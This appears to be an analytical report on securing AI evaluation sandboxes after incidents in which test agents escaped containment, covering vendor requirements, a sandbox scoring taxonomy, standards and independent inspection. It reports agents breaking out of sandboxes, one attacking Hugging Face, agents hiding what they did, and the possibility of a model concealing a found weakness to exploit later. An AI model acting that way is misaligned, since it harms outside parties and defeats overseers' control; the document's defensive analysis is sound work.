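Developers get some of their environments from outside firms. Anthropic uses these firms because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone and assess its models independently. But dividing the work can leave nobody responsible for a particular safeguard. If the company in the office test bought its simulated office from a vendor, the company and the vendor might each assume the other had blocked internet access. A similar misunderstanding between Anthropic and its test provider, Irregular, left the connection open in the July incidents.

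On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following practices:

- Run security tests without internet access by default, keep the keys to the model's API outside the sandbox, and verify this setup before every evaluation.
- Have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.
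- Confirm that each exercise can be solved.
- State in every prompt which targets, actions and network connections are permitted.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

These practices address the faults behind the incidents well, but some are hard to apply. The rule on solvable exercises, if applied strictly, could exclude the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. The escape test also depends on the model's effort. A model could hide a weakness it found in order to use it later, so providers should also test the sandbox with other models and human attackers.

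The requirements also apply only to security tests that partners run with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents, so a vendor of simulated offices might never have to meet them. They depend on the providers' commitment, although Anthropic had promised in July to do more rigorous assurance work with its vendors.

Providers would pay for the extra checks first and probably pass the cost on to developers. If checking a sandbox costs $50,000, that adds $5 per run over 10,000 runs, but $500 per run over 100. Small providers would find the checks harder to afford, and if they left the market, developers would lose some of the variety they sought from outside providers.

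### The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy

A buyer who wants to compare sandboxes first has to know what each vendor means by the word. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposes an open scheme that divides a sandbox into seven layers. Each layer gets a strength score:

- 0 means no enforcement.
- 1 means that the agent can ignore the rule.
- 2 means that software enforces the rule and the agent cannot bypass it from inside, but an operator could change it.
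- 3 means that the kernel enforces the rule and nothing can undo it once it applies.
- 4 means that the thing to be protected does not exist inside the sandbox.

A second score measures how finely an operator can set the control, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (separate rules for each resource). The scheme also records which operating systems and infrastructure a product needs. The following strength scores are for E2B, a cloud service that uses microVMs, and Warden, which adds controls on credentials and actions.

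| Layer | Question | E2B | Warden | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host? | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2. Resource limits | Can it exhaust the memory or disk? | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3. File boundary | What can it read, change or delete? | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4. Network boundary | What can it contact? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Credentials | Can it see or steal secrets? | 1 | 2 | 2 |
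| 6. Action governance | Can it perform destructive operations? | None | 2 | 2 |
| 7. Observability and audit | Can people see what it did? | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The combined score for each layer is the higher of the two. The taxonomy then checks specific threats against the layers that matter for them. For example, it counts data theft as addressed only if layers 3, 4 and 5 all score at least 2. If *s*(*p*, *l*) is the strength of product *p* at layer *l*, the condition is

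min (max *s*(*p*, *l*)) ≥ 2,

where the maximum is over the products used and the minimum is over layers 3, 4 and 5. E2B fails alone because an agent can read its secrets, but it passes with Warden. The scheme can therefore identify a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, which georgebuilds calls the most common setup and "a false sense of security".

The threshold for layer 4 may be too low. In TechRadar, the chief executive of Coder tried to score the sandbox from the July OpenAI incident and rated its network boundary at about 2, which would meet the threshold, yet that boundary failed. He rated the credentials at 0 or 1, so the setup would probably have failed the check for data theft anyway, but OpenAI had not published enough for him to score every layer.

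He also points out that the taxonomy does not cover what happens after containment fails, such as shutting down the agent or replacing stolen credentials. It also does not score how quickly an alert reaches a person. Nearly all the scores for the 26 products come from documentation rather than hands-on tests, and georgebuilds describes the first version as pending community review. Volunteers can contribute scores at little cost, but somebody would have to pay to test each product and retest it after updates.

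The taxonomy also leaves out realism, task validity and grading, which safety research needs. An empty container with no network or credentials could score very well, even though an office assistant tested in it would have no work to do.

### Official standards and independent inspection

Existing frameworks would not fill these gaps. The TechRadar article reviews several of them and finds that none scores an individual sandbox. The software-security group OWASP lists threats to agents, the US standards agency NIST covers how organisations manage AI risk, and the research organisation MITRE catalogues attack techniques. RAND, a policy research institute, defines five security levels, but they are for protecting a model's weights from theft.

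OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to general risk-management standards such as ISO 42001. A standard for managing AI can require a company to assign responsibility for its sandboxes and keep records, but a standard for the sandboxes themselves would have to be more specific. It could, for example, require testers to attack every permitted network route before a run. Developers and test providers would pay to comply, and taxpayers would probably pay for enforcement.

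Legal rules also have to apply before release, when developers run models without their usual safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said OpenAI supports mandatory US safety requirements based on a model's capabilities. Such requirements could cover test sandboxes, but only if they applied that early.

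METR proposes that companies log serious incidents and let independent researchers lead or review the investigations. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes and attempts to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to internal models and non-public information. The count shows that the problem is not confined to one company, but it does not show how often such incidents occur.

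In the most thorough investigations, researchers would also remove parts of the training data and retrain the model to see what changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. By comparison, METR had three people at OpenAI for six days after the July incident (METR, 2026).

The proposals meet different needs, and different people would pay for them.

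| Proposal | Need it would meet | What it would leave open | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared open infrastructure | A secure and flexible starting point | Realistic worlds and valid tasks | Public institutes to build it; users for machines and upkeep |
| Provider requirements | Clear responsibility for isolation, scope and solvable tasks | Realism, and proof that providers comply | Providers, then the developers that hire them |
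| Scoring schemes | A way to compare boundaries | Realism, and the response to an escape | Volunteers at first; vendors or buyers for hands-on tests |
| Official standards | A minimum that competitors also have to meet | Faults that nobody has written a rule for | Developers and providers; taxpayers for enforcement |
| Independent inspection | Facts that a company might miss or withhold | Harm that occurs before the inspection | Developers for access; donors, governments or a shared fund for inspectors |

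Payment matters most for independent inspection, because an inspector that depends on one developer for income has a reason not to offend that developer. Even METR, which took no payment from OpenAI, relied on free access to the company's models. A fund that all large developers paid into would reduce this dependence.

None of the proposals would provide much funding for realistic test environments. Public funders could support shared ones, but if these are published, later models may learn the scenarios in training. A shared library would therefore need to restrict some environments to approved testers and have money to replace them regularly.

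### What to fix first

Many security practitioners would start with the sandbox's boundary. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes the OpenAI incident as mainly a matter of containment and argues that the outcome still depends on long-established security fundamentals. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* quotes Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security: "Don't rely on intent, rely on controls." Blocking a connection works whatever the agent intends, and testers can check that the block is in place much more easily than they can check the agent's intent.

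These companies have a commercial interest in security controls, but Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents. In *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, the security company CrowdStrike reports that none of its offensive test agents has escaped its seven layers of control. The strength of that evidence depends on how often and how hard the agents tried to escape.

The main problem with relying on boundaries is that designers have to anticipate what the agent will try. Anthropic's engineers report that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions in unexpected ways. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI for treating the July incident as a mostly ordinary problem. Repairing the proxy does not change an agent that was willing to use it to attack another company. A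 stronger boundary also does not help a company predict how its assistant will behave once it has a real email account.

More realistic simulated worlds would help with that question and would let testers find dangerous behaviour before it affected anyone outside the sandbox. Anthropic's attempts to recreate its incidents show the need for them. A language model wrote the messages from the simulated people, and the company acknowledges that they may read that way and so reveal that the scenario is a test.

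But no simulation will cover everything, and Anthropic expects that models' actions may eventually become too sophisticated to simulate realistically. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SecureWorld that testing can show that a system fails but can never certify that a model won't attempt something. He is right, but tests can still put an upper bound on how often a failure occurs under known conditions, which may be enough for a decision about an office assistant with few permissions.

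Deployment provides evidence of how agents behave without requiring developers to simulate an environment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees gave a long-running model work that test designers had not thought of. This limited internal use revealed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

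Limited deployment reveals a failure only after somebody has experienced it. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, one day before it disclosed that its internal research runs had harmed Hugging Face. Limited deployment is a reasonable way to learn about mistakes that staff will notice and can reverse. The company in the office test might let its assistant draft emails for a month before letting it send any, then let it make small payments. It should not use real work to test whether the assistant would leak the merger draft, because a leak cannot be reversed.

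Anthropic argues that Claude should also behave appropriately when the other layers of protection fail. A model's own behavior is the only protection that stays with it when a customer puts it in a new harness or a tester forgets to close a connection. Anthropic found that training on tasks that reward a model for accepting failure can help.

However, Anthropic had an early version of Mythos 5 with some of this training but released one without it. Employees found the released version much more usable, the company suspected that the training made the model lazy, and its alignment tests showed only a small difference between the two. Anthropic now considers the decision a mistake. A developer that relies on a model's good behaviour therefore needs to measure it reliably, and to accept some loss of usefulness when the measurements are uncertain.

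To see what a model does when a boundary fails, testers can leave a gap in a sandbox that leads to a simulated internet, and enclose both in a second, closed sandbox. The outer sandbox has to be strong because testers are deliberately giving the agent a chance to break out of the inner one. The simulated internet has to be convincing, or the model may treat its actions as harmless. Testers can use records from real deployments to decide what the simulation should contain.
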